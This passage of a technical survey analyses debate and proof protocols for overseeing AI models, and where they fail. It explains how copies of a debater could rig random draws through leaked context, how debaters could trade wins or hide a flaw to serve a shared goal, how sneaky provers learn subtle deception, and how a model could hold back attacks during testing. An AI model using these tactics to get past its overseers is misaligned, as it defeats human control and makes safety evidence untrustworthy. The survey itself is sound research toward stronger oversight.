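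That last guarantee assumes the human answers at the end of each debate are correct. If people answer 1% of these questions wrongly and unpredictably, an honest Alice loses about 47 of the 4,700 debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about five more. To tell them apart, an overseer would need roughly 90,000 debates and an accurate figure for the human error rate. Predictable mistakes do less harm because Alice can name the answer people will give. A few wrong answers at the end also do not change the conclusion of an insensitive argument.

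Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. If the questions at the end points are all different, a checker needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers, even when Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument. The protocol behind IP = PSPACE avoids such limits, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible to adapt its methods to human judgment, because nobody can read the code behind human judgment. A model judge has code that one could analyse, but a proof about that code would establish only what the model would answer, not whether the answer is right.

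Chen and colleagues do without a second debater for robust computations, which are insensitive in a similar way. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays correct when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover commits to the full list of questions and answers, and gives a short proof that the computation with those answers produces the claimed output. The verifier then opens on the order of 1/ε random entries and asks people those questions himself. If ε is 5% and more than 5% of the entries are false, 90 random checks miss them all less than 1% of the time. If 5% or fewer are false, the output is still right. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the list. By the measure of Li and colleagues, an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε.

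Robustness limits how many answers may be wrong but not which ones, so the errors can be correlated in any way. But to make ordinary tasks robust, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, which again works only if the errors are largely independent. If five people share a misconception that affects 10% of the questions, their majority answers will still be wrong on that 10%.

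### Errors that people share

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list protocols that mitigate systematic human error among the improvements that debate still needs. One approach is to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which. Bob chooses a classifier that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and he may write in the answer himself whenever the debate reaches a marked question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Bob can't write out a classifier for every possible question, so the developers would save a copy of him at the start and ask that copy about each question, resetting it every time. They would also sample ordinary questions to check that the copy doesn't mark too many.

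The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer them to strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters produce, but not how often people get them wrong, because many have no reliable answer to compare with. They could pay teams of experts to examine a sample. Failing that, they could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but this would not show that the chosen ε is safe.

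The rule can also give Bob too much power. If he chooses the classifier after seeing the question, he can use all his marks on the answers that matter to that question. In a pool of a million possible questions, a limit of 1% lets him overwrite 10,000 answers, which is enough to defeat an honest argument that relies on 500 answers.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the same problem at the scale of a research programme. They consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research, and people or agents combine the results to estimate the probability that the next model is safe to deploy. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory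 has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten are unreliable, even if nobody made a mistake within any of them.

Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to agents sharing weights, training data and reward models, to human reviewers having common biases, and to whole fields using the same methods and assumptions. They expect the similarity between agents to make automated research more correlated than human research. They also warn that measuring correlation between pairs of results is not enough. For example, suppose three checks each fail half the time, the first two independently, and the third fails exactly when only one of the first two does. Any two checks are independent, but either none or exactly two of the three fail, so the majority is wrong 75% of the time instead of the 50% expected if all three were independent. Correlations can also appear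 suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues say debate does not yet solve this, because debate protocols usually combine subclaims by simple logic, whereas a safety estimate has to combine uncertain results that depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also suggest reducing the number of pieces of evidence. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and the developers would score them by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check the new studies directly. A simpler alternative is for an agent to pick out the most important existing papers.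 This leaves fewer correlations to model, but the estimate depends on the agent's judgment of which papers matter.

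## Debate protocols that rely on separate copies of a model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a majority vote among them. Some debate protocols still use copies, because a dishonest debater may contradict itself if a copy of it has to answer without knowing how the debate has gone. These protocols assume that the copies cannot communicate with each other. Cryptographers have made the same assumption in proofs with several provers since 1988, and know a good deal about which kinds of contact between provers do harm.

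### Questioning a copy

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced this technique, called cross-examination, in 2020. It came out of experiments at OpenAI in which people argued about physics puzzles before a judge who didn't know the subject. The dishonest debater often avoided being caught by using a phrase in two senses. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three of them are no greater than 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the three, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the two, she lists 5 and 7, counting 5 twice.

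Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack. If it says yes, he objects that the two ranges overlap, and if it says no, he objects that only 7 is left. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. So Alice has to settle on one meaning even though she never wrote it down.

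In the theoretical model, where both debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the OpenAI team proposed, but had not tested, teams of two in which one partner leaves the room before the debate and later answers questions from the other's notes. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies, or removing earlier debate messages from the model's context before asking it the question.

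The argument for cross-examination also relies on the debaters being copies of each other. To attack the right part of Alice's argument, Bob has to know how her copies will answer, and he can predict this if he is the same model. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that developers would probably want two copies of one model. A commenter on the original proposal objected that copies need not know the same things, because each could spend its computing time on its own side of the question. The reply was that the two could share their internal activations as well as their weights, though it was uncertain whether this would work. The team also worried that the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle.

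### A debate that tosses coins

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use copies for another purpose, to produce random numbers that neither debater controls. Their protocol deals with long tasks in which some steps depend on human judgments that people disagree about. One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to judge whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw, and perhaps three in four people would say it does.

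The result of such a task is a matter of chance, because it depends on whom one asks. Alice claims that the task would end in "yes" with probability at least 2/3 if a random person made each judgment, and Bob disputes this. The protocol covers only claims for which the probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. The debaters then go through one possible run of the task, which has T steps. Each round deals with one step:

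1. Alice states the probability p that the step comes out as 1, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. Call the result z.
4. Alice records a 1 if z is at most p, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Bob lets the round stand or aborts the debate.

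If Bob never aborts, the last recorded bit is the verdict. If he aborts, the judge checks only the probability p that Alice stated in that round. The judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to p. In the caffeine example, suppose Alice states 0.75 for "this study has a clear flaw" and the copies return 0.62 and 0.31. Then z is 0.93, which is above 0.75, so she records a 0 and the review treats the study as sound. The random draw simulates asking one person, who has a one-in-four chance of finding no flaw.

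Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that the task is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every human probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. K plays much the same role as ρ in prover–estimator debate. The judge allows Alice an error of up to 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up. This leaves her some choice of which numbers to state. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use this choice to convey information unrelated to the claim.

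If a claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. A majority vote over about 130 debates would reduce both error probabilities to 1%, because the errors come from the protocol's own random draws.

The number of human answers doesn't grow with T, but it is very large. After an abort, the judge needs

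r = 192 · d² · ln 100

answers to the disputed question. Even with K = 1, this is nearly 20 million, because he has to measure a proportion to within 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that make the proof work, and better ones would reduce the figure, but it would still grow with the square of K.

### What a leak would allow

Bob's right to abort protects the judge against wrong probabilities but not against rigged random numbers. The judge never tests those numbers, and he doesn't need to if at least one of the two is uniformly random and independent of the other, because their sum is then uniformly random even if the other is rigged.

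Suppose Alice and her copies agree that every copy will answer 0.2. In each round, z is then Bob's random number shifted by 0.2, which is just as random, so the agreement doesn't help her.

Suppose that her copy can see the main session, where Bob's copy has just answered 0.62. She has correctly stated a probability of 0.75 for the flaw, but wants the review to include the study. Her copy answers 0.20, z is 0.82, and she records that there is no flaw. If she wanted to exclude the study, her copy would answer 0.40, making z 0.02. Every probability she states is correct, so if Bob aborts, the judge's test will very probably favour her. If he doesn't abort, she chooses the final bit. She can get a "yes" almost every time, even if the task would otherwise end in "yes" only once in a thousand runs. A dishonest Bob whose copies could see the session could defeat a true claim in the same way.

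The copy needs to learn only one number to do this. Isolation serves the same purpose as the sealed envelope in Haitner's guessing game, where the prover had to choose her bit without knowing the verifier's. A developer can break the isolation by accident, for instance if the software that prepares the copy's prompt includes the latest debate messages.

Bob's numbers also have to be unpredictable, which is difficult for a language model. If his copies always answered 0.42, Alice's could agree beforehand to answer 0.59. Then z would be 0.01 in every round, and any step with more than a 1% chance of coming out as 1 would do so. Alice's copies wouldn't need to exchange any messages during the debate.

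Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a version of the theorem in which the random numbers come from outside the debate. If a developer likewise used an ordinary random number generator, the coin toss would no longer depend on isolation, but cross-examination that looks for contradictions still would.

### Provers that agree on everything beforehand

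A multi-prover interactive proof has one verifier and two or more provers, none of whom can hear the verifier's conversations with the others. MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check in this way. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that MIP = NEXP. Adding a second prover therefore expands the class of problems the verifier can check from PSPACE to NEXP, as cross-examination does for debate.

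The extra power comes from checking one prover's answers against the other's. Suppose a written proof is so long that the verifier can read only 1,000 entries, choosing each after seeing the ones before. A single prover asked for these entries can make them up as she goes along. With two provers, the verifier asks the first for all 1,000 entries, then picks one of those positions at random and asks the second for that entry. The second prover sees only one question, so her answer can depend only on that question, as if she had written the whole proof in advance. If the claim is false, a proof fixed in advance is unlikely to convince the verifier. To convince him, the first prover must therefore almost always contradict the second somewhere, which he notices with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Repeating the whole test about 4,600 times lowers the chance that he accepts a false claim to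 about 1%.

A copy under cross-examination has the same role as the prover in a multi-prover proof who sees only one question. Debate avoids most of the repetitions such a proof needs because the opponent points out the contradiction. Neither check works if the copy or the single-question prover can see the main session, because it can then repeat whatever was said there.

The soundness condition for a multi-prover proof covers every set of provers, including sets in which all of them are dishonest and agree on a complete strategy before the session begins. Copies of one model share weights, which amounts to such an agreement, so the guarantee already allows for it. The guarantee fails if the copies pass messages during the session.

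Multi-prover proofs can remain sound even when the provers have a stronger link than a prior agreement. Two provers who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate their answers in ways that no agreement allows, though still without sending messages. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, constructed proofs that remain sound against such provers. A prover might also learn something from when a question arrives. Babai and colleagues exclude this by definition, and note that a protocol can also prevent it by fixing the order and time of every message in advance.

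Debate makes different demands on the two sides:

| Protocol | Who may cheat | What soundness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-prover proof | All the provers | No messages between provers during a session |
| Debate | One debater | The other debater plays honestly |
| Debate with cross-examination | One debater and all its copies | The other debater plays honestly, and the copies cannot see the main session |

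In an ordinary debate, each opponent reads everything the other writes, and this does no harm. Communication is harmful only between a debater and its own copies.

Whether the provers can safely exchange messages also depends on how sessions overlap. In the protocol with 1,000 questions, Babai and colleagues point out that the provers may talk between repetitions, because the chance of catching them in each repetition holds whatever they learned in earlier ones. If sessions run concurrently, however, one may end in the middle of another, and the provers may have no safe time to talk. For a model, retraining is one way information passes between sessions, because the new weights depend on earlier debates. This is harmless as long as each debate, including its cross-examination, ends before the update.

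### Two rounds that are no harder than one

Parallel sessions can cause trouble even when the provers never communicate. Uriel Feige found a game that shows this. The verifier sends one random bit to Carol and another to Dan. Each replies with a name, Carol or Dan, and a bit. They win if both name the same player and state the bit that player received. To win, one of them has to guess the other's bit, so they can win at most half the time.

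Suppose the verifier plays two games at once, with independent bits. Carol and Dan agree to name Carol in game 1 and Dan in game 2. In both games, Carol states the bit she received in game 1, and Dan states the bit he received in game 2. They win both games if those two bits are equal and lose both otherwise, so they win both with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for independent games. In the envelope game, the cheating prover had to relay messages between the copies to get the same effect. Here, each player only needs to see both questions before answering either.

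This advantage cannot last as the number of games grows. In 1995, Ran Raz proved that parallel repetition of any two-prover game eventually reduces the error exponentially. If the best strategy wins one game with probability 1 − ε, and ε is at most 1/2, then the chance of winning n parallel games is at most

(1 − εᶜ)^(a·n/s)

where s is the length of the answers, and a and c are positive constants.

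Raz later showed, in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, that the decline can be slower than researchers had hoped. His example uses a circle of m points, where m is odd. The provers claim to have coloured the points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one point, choosing the same point for both half the time and two neighbouring points otherwise. The provers can cheat by using a colouring in which only one pair of neighbours match, which wins with probability 1 − 1/(2m). With 101 points, 202 independent games would reduce their success to 37%. If n games are played in parallel, however, the provers can keep their chance of losing any of them on the order of √n/m. A similar reduction then takes a number of games that grows with m², or roughly 10,000 for 101 points.

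An AI overseer can avoid this problem because a developer can copy a model as many times as needed. If each game has its own pair of copies and each copy sees only one question, no answer can depend on the questions in another game. The chance of winning all n games is then at most the product of the chances of winning each one, whatever strategy the copies agreed on beforehand. In Feige's game, they would win both rounds at most a quarter of the time.

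But the developer now has to isolate 2n copies instead of two, and isolation can fail in practice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. A developer can test for leaks by inserting a random marker into the main session and checking whether the copies' answers vary with it. This test would catch an accidental leak, but a copy with access to the marker would pass if it deliberately ignored it.

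### Trading wins between debates

Even if a developer isolates the copies perfectly, debate's guarantee depends on one debater honestly opposing the other. Training is supposed to produce this opposition by making the game zero-sum, so it matters whether the game stays zero-sum when the same two debaters face each other repeatedly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set Alice's payoff in a debate to the probability that the judge accepts her claim, and Bob's to 1 minus that probability. If each debater's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs over k debates, the two totals always add up to k, so no deal can leave both better off. Irving and colleagues argue that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play, and their argument therefore still holds even if the debaters can talk freely between debates.

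A pair of debates can fail if the two debaters weigh them differently. Suppose Alice gains 3 for winning the first debate and loses 3 for losing it, while the second is worth 1 to her. For Bob, the first is worth 1 and the second 3. If they are evenly matched and both try to win, each expects 0 overall. If Bob deliberately loses the first debate and Alice the second, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. Both still prefer winning to losing in each debate taken alone, so nothing looks wrong to a judge who sees one debate at a time. But if Bob was right in the first debate, the judge accepts a false claim.

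Such a bargain is hard to keep. If Bob gives way in the first debate and Alice then fights the second, she expects 3 instead of 2, and he expects −1. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to give way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Players can still cooperate if they expect to meet again and can punish a breach, and in training the same debaters might meet millions of times. Two copies of one model may also have reason to trust each other, because the reasoning that leads one to keep the bargain will probably lead the other to keep it too.

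Debaters have no reason to trade wins if the developer rewards every win equally, or weights important debates more heavily but uses the same weights for both sides. Some ordinary-looking rules, however, give them a common interest. If the developer penalises both debaters for long transcripts, both gain when one concedes early. If the developer keeps any debater that wins at least 40% of its debates, both can ensure they are kept by sharing the wins, whether or not the right side wins each time.

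Debaters may also share a goal that is unrelated to the rewards. Suppose Alice and Bob, copies of one model, debate whether a piece of code is safe, and both value its approval at h. Bob, who argues that it isn't safe, gains 1 if he wins and loses 1 if he loses. He knows about a flaw that would convince the judge. If he points it out, he gets 1. If he keeps quiet, he loses but the code is approved, so he gets h − 1, which is more whenever h is above 2. He doesn't need a promise from Alice, a second debate or any message between them, so isolating the copies would not prevent this.

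Shared weights are therefore a greater danger to debate than to multi-prover proofs, which assume that all the provers may be working together. A developer could test Bob by giving Alice claims with planted flaws and checking whether he reports the flaws. If the planted claims don't matter to the model's goals, Bob will report those flaws but may still keep quiet about the code.

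## Provers that maximise reward over many tasks

In the last example, Bob keeps quiet about the flaw only because he cares more about getting the code approved than about winning the debate. A debater who cared only about the reward would have reported it. How far an overseer can trust a protocol may therefore depend on the prover's goals.

Cryptographers assume a worst-case adversary. Soundness limits how often any strategy can succeed, regardless of what the prover wants or whether she would think of that strategy. Economists assume a rational prover, who maximises her payment. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, by Chen, McCauley and Singh, describes one who may lie, but only to be paid more. An AI model fits neither description exactly, because training may produce a strategy that is neither the most damaging nor the one that earns the most reward.

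### Paying for the true answer

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) proposed a protocol for rational provers. The verifier has a fixed budget and pays the prover an amount that depends on their conversation. He chooses the payment rule so that she expects to earn the most by telling the truth. He never checks her answer and may not be able to.

Suppose he wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ ways of setting n variables to true or false satisfy a logical formula. He can test one setting quickly but not all of them. The prover claims that a fraction q of them satisfy the formula. He then tests one setting at random and pays her

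- 2q − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it satisfies the formula
- 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² + 1 if it does not.

This is Brier's scoring rule, a way of rewarding forecasters, with a constant added so that the reward is never negative. It treats her claim as a forecast of the result of the verifier's random test. If the true fraction is p, claiming q lowers her expected reward by 2(p − q)², so her best claim is q = p. If 30% of the settings satisfy the formula, her expected reward is 1.58 for claiming 30%, 1.56 for claiming 40% and 1.50 for claiming 50%.

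The prover sends only a single number, yet this method works for every problem in #P, the class of problems whose answer is the number of solutions. In an ordinary one-message proof, the verifier can probably check only problems in NP. Rational proofs lose this advantage with polynomially many rounds, where both they and interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE.

The penalty for a wrong answer can be tiny. If the formula has 100 variables and the prover's count is off by one, she loses about 10⁻⁶⁰. *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2014) points out that a prover who has to pay for her computation may prefer a default answer that costs nothing, such as 0. In the example with 30%, claiming 0 earns 1.40 on average, which is 0.18 less than the true answer earns, so she will not count if counting costs her more than that.

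The verifier can solve this by multiplying the payment until the prover would lose more by answering wrongly than he would spend on the computation, but the verifier's budget limits how large the payment can be. Azar concludes that, under standard assumptions, rational proofs for #P need a budget that grows exponentially. The protocols in his thesis handle easier problems with a polynomial budget.

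### A hundred guesses for the price of one answer

*Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) shows that multiplying the payment doesn't help when the prover has many tasks to choose from. Its motivating example is volunteer computing, in which people's computers work through a long queue of tasks and earn a reward for each. Suppose an honest answer takes 100 units of effort and pays 1, while a guess takes 1 unit and pays 0.5 on average. For a single task, the honest answer pays twice as much. But a prover with 100 units to spend can earn 1 by answering one task honestly or 50 by guessing on a hundred. Multiplying the payment by a thousand raises these totals to 1,000 and 50,000, so guessing still earns fifty times as much.

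Published protocols have this weakness. In one, the prover counts the ones in a string of n bits, and the verifier pays her by Brier's rule after looking at one random bit. An honest prover reads all n bits and earns at most 2. A prover who names a random number from 0 to n earns

2 − (2n + 1)/(3n)

on average, or about 1.33 for long strings. In the time it takes to read one string of 100 bits, she can guess at a hundred strings and earn about 133. Brier's rule pays nearly the full amount for an answer that is nearly right, and a substantial amount even for one that is far off.

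Unlike in the relay attacks, no message passes between the sessions. The verifier draws fresh randomness each time and has no secret that his verdicts could reveal. Only the prover's limited effort connects the sessions, since she can put it all into one task or spread it over many.

The bound k·s on accepted false claims doesn't help, because a rational proof has no small soundness error s. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro explain in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* that the verifier may accept a false claim in this model, but making one would be irrational. If guessing earns more reward, a rational prover could get all her answers wrong.

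### Making guesses unprofitable

Campanelli and Gennaro therefore proposed a stronger definition. Suppose an honest prover spends effort C on a task and expects payment R. A rational proof is sequentially composable if a prover who spends no more than C in total, over any number of tasks, expects at most R + ε. If the verifier always pays either R or nothing, it is enough that a prover who spends effort c gets paid with probability at most

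c/C + ε

for a negligible ε. In the example, a guess takes a hundredth of the honest effort, so it may succeed only about 1% of the time.

One way to achieve this is for the verifier to do a little of the work himself. The prover answers 100 tasks. The verifier picks one at random, solves it, and pays for the whole batch only if her answer to that one is right. If she solved 30 and made up the rest, she gets paid about 30% of the time, assuming the answers are too long to guess. An overseer who has people check a random 1% of answers could use the same rule, but only on tasks that people can do.

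Campanelli and Gennaro also wanted a verifier who does far less work than a single task requires. In their protocol, the prover states the result of a computation and the two numbers that went into its last step. The verifier checks that step, tosses a coin to choose one of the two numbers, and asks how she got it. They repeat this until they reach the original data. If a result is wrong but the step that produced it checks out, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. This holds at every level, so in a computation with d levels he catches a wrong result with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ. Debate handles the count of primes in much the same way, except that an opponent picks the half that contains an error, instead of a coin picking one at random.

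With ten levels, the verifier may catch a wrong result only once in 1,024 sessions. That is enough for one task if the reward is large enough, but not for a long queue of tasks. A full tree with ten levels has 1,023 steps, so a prover who does the work of only one step should get paid at most once in 1,023 attempts. To reach that rate, the verifier would have to repeat the check about 7,100 times, which takes roughly 70 times as much work as the computation itself.

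Much of the difficulty comes from a prover who waits until the coin tosses reveal which part of the computation the verifier will check. She can then do that part correctly and make up the rest. The verifier can prevent this by demanding instant replies, but the network delay may be longer than the time she needs to cheat. He can also make her commit to all her intermediate results before the first coin toss. Campanelli and Gennaro show that if the prover has to work in advance, a small, fixed number of repetitions is enough for some regular computations, such as the fast Fourier transform.

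*Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) extended the method to every polynomial-time computation that uses little memory. The prover records the computer's complete state after each step. The verifier uses the coin tosses to choose two neighbouring states, and he pays if the second follows from the first. If the prover did t of 1,000 steps correctly, she gets paid with probability about t/1,000.

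This keeps cheating from earning more than honest work, but cheating can still earn the same. A prover who does half the steps of two computations and gives false results for both expects the same payment as one who finishes a single computation. The guarantee also assumes that she can't guess the computer's states with little computation, and that the tasks come from a distribution on which she has no shortcuts. Without the second assumption, she might already know some answers or reuse work from a similar task. Both are likely for a language model, which has been trained on many problems and solutions.

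A similar problem arises within a single session when the verifier needs the answer to a smaller question from one proof before he can check the main proof. The prover might lose a little by lying about the smaller question but gain much more on the main proof. Campanelli and Gennaro prevent this by shrinking the main payment. For example, if the lie loses her 0.1 and the main proof pays at most 1, multiplying the main payment by 0.05 limits her gain from the lie to 0.05. Prover–estimator debate uses the same idea when it raises the stakes in later rounds, which deal with smaller claims.

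Rational proofs also depend on the prover not knowing the verifier's choices in advance. Designers often use the Fiat–Shamir method to remove the need for a live verifier, generating his coin tosses by applying a public hash function to the conversation. Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, found that two established rational protocols, including Campanelli and Gennaro's from 2015, lose their guarantee when converted this way. The verifier reads only a few positions of the input, and the prover can work out which ones. She can then change the input slightly where he won't look, give an honest proof for the changed input, and collect the full payment for a false result. Including a fingerprint of the whole input in the hash blocks this attack, but Campanelli and Datta found others, in which the prover searches for a false claim that still pays well.

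### When training rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning usually doesn't let a model use effort saved on one question to answer more questions, which is what makes guessing profitable in volunteer computing. The developer fixes how many answers the model gives to each question and rewards each answer separately, so with the payments above, an honest answer earns 1 and a guess earns 0.5. GRPO separates the questions further by comparing answers only within one question.

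The problem returns if effort on one task reduces the reward for others. An agent that gets a list of tasks, a time limit and a reward for every accepted answer is in the same position as the volunteer. Penalising long answers has a similar effect even with a single question. If each unit of effort reduces the reward by 0.01, the honest answer earns 0 and the guess earns 0.49. With these rewards, guessing is the better strategy whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.005 per unit. A strict length limit can rule out honest work altogether, as the answer format did in Zhou's experiments with a fixed judge.

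Training may also fail to follow the incentives that a rational proof provides. In the 30% example, claiming 31% lowers the prover's average reward by only 0.0002, while the reward for an honest answer varies by about 0.37 from one random test to the next. A developer comparing the average rewards for the two claims would need nearly seven million independent answers of each kind before the difference was as large as the statistical error. A rational prover would still choose 30%, but a model trained on fewer answers might settle on 31%, or another nearby value, because the difference in average reward would be smaller than the statistical error.

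Training also cannot reinforce an answer that the model never gives. Guessing is easy from the start, while an honest solution might need a long chain of steps that the model rarely completes. The model may learn to guess long before it receives the higher reward for an honest solution.

A reward also gives a prover no reason to be truthful if she has no true answer to offer. Campanelli and colleagues note that when a claim is false, a rational prover can only go through the protocol and collect whatever reward it gives. A developer can add a better option, as Yue and Vance did by giving a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". A model then gets more reward from guessing than from admitting ignorance only if the judge accepts more than half of its guesses.

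### Provers trained against a verifier

In a prover–verifier game, the prover's reward depends on a verifier that is also learning. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues examine when this leads to a sound verifier. The verifier is rewarded for being right, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question.

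If the prover goes first and the verifier adapts to her, her best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about which claims are true. Her penalty is −log v, where v is the probability he gives to "yes". Suppose half the claims are true. If her messages reveal which, his probability for the false claims approaches 0, and her penalty on those claims grows without limit. If her messages are noise, he gives every claim a probability of 1/2, and her penalty is only about 0.69 per claim. The paper calls this "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can find out what is true.

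If the verifier learns the question before choosing a strategy, it can give the right answer and ignore the prover. This works in the theory, where the verifier can pick any strategy, but the verifier learns nothing about checking proofs. If both choose their strategies at the same time, before seeing the question, a sound protocol is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages, so the prover has no reason to improve them.

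The game leads reliably to a sound and complete protocol only if the verifier chooses first and neither player can rely on the verifier knowing the question in advance. The verifier then has to choose a way of checking that will withstand whatever the prover does next. The paper proves that the equilibria of games meeting these conditions are exactly the sound and complete protocols, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find an equilibrium.

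In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier rejected it. The protocol still worked when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to convince it. Verifiers that had trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, because they had never had to reject a false proof.

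When Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models, they used a reward rule under which an answer that fits the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, always earns more than one that doesn't. Among answers that fit, the more convincing one earns more. The sneaky prover therefore can't earn a high reward by giving a convincing correct solution. In each round, the verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, so its training data includes old tricks as well as new ones.

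As the verifiers became harder to fool, the sneaky provers' mistakes became subtler. When GPT-4 graded the sneaky solutions step by step, it rated more of the steps correct in later rounds. An overseer who deployed only the verifier and the helpful prover would benefit, but the training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem like the one for verifier-first games, but only for provers that can be any function. They point out that real language models don't meet this condition, and that nothing guarantees neural networks will reach the equilibrium efficiently. They also needed problems with known answers, because otherwise no one could tell which of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong.

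In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate by prompting language models to argue before weaker models, without training them to win. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer assigned to it at random. They were also more accurate than judges who answered alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but this comparison gave mixed results on other tasks. Because the debaters had never been rewarded for finding the judge's weaknesses, these results can't show how accurate the judges would be with debaters trained to win.

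### Whether good averages are enough

Researchers disagree about whether oversight needs worst-case soundness. Kirchner and colleagues consider a perfectly robust verifier unrealistic, whether it is a model or a person, and note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against adversarial inputs has had limited success. They ask instead whether a verifier can withstand models of the same kind as the one it has to check. Worst-case soundness may also be unnecessary because training is a limited search that may never find the best attack. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the model did not learn to exploit the judge in any of the three runs where nobody had first shown it how.

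The opposing view is that training is a very large search. Suppose a model produces a particular attack once in a million answers. In a run of 76,800 answers, like those of Lyu and colleagues, it has only about a 7% chance of finding the attack. In a run of ten million, it will almost certainly find the attack, probably about ten times, and each success makes the attack more likely. An error rate measured in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a run a hundred times as long.

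Both views assume that the model tries to earn its reward. A model with aims of its own might hold back, which makes a good average even less informative. Suppose it knows an argument that would always fool the judge but never uses it during testing. If testers find no accepted false claims in 10,000 sessions, they might conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.03%. That bound holds for sessions like those tested, but the judge's soundness error is 1 because the model could fool the judge whenever it chose.

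The same can happen during training, where researchers call it exploration hacking. A model that avoids a certain kind of answer never receives a reward for it, so training can't reinforce it. If this makes the model perform worse than it could, its developers may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. This behaviour gives up reward in the current session, so it can make sense only for a prover that also cares about later ones, as when a debater gives up one win in exchange for another.

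A developer can try to overcome this by showing the model examples of the behaviour, as Lyu and colleagues did for a different reason, but the developer has to know what to demonstrate. Rewarding a model for deceiving the verifier, as in the sneaky role, gives it a reason to reveal its attacks, but a model that is holding back could also hold back in that role. Searching directly for messages that convince a frozen verifier, as Anil and colleagues did, doesn't rely on the prover's cooperation but works only if the verifier is a model.

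### Verifiers that are sound whatever the prover does

The dispute matters much less if the verifier is provably sound, since soundness holds against every prover, however it was trained. In 2024, Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which learn to give an answer with a proof that a fixed algorithm can check. Kirchner and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which also trains the verifier.

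One of the tasks was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model that answers g for the numbers a and b also gives two whole numbers u and v, and the verifier checks that g divides both a and b and that

u·a + v·b = g

Any common divisor of a and b also divides u·a + v·b, so if u·a + v·b = g, no common divisor is greater than g. For 1,071 and 462, the model can answer 21 and support it with u = −3 and v = 7, since −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. If it answers 7, which is a common divisor but not the greatest, no integers u and v will work, because 1,071u + 462v is always a multiple of 21.

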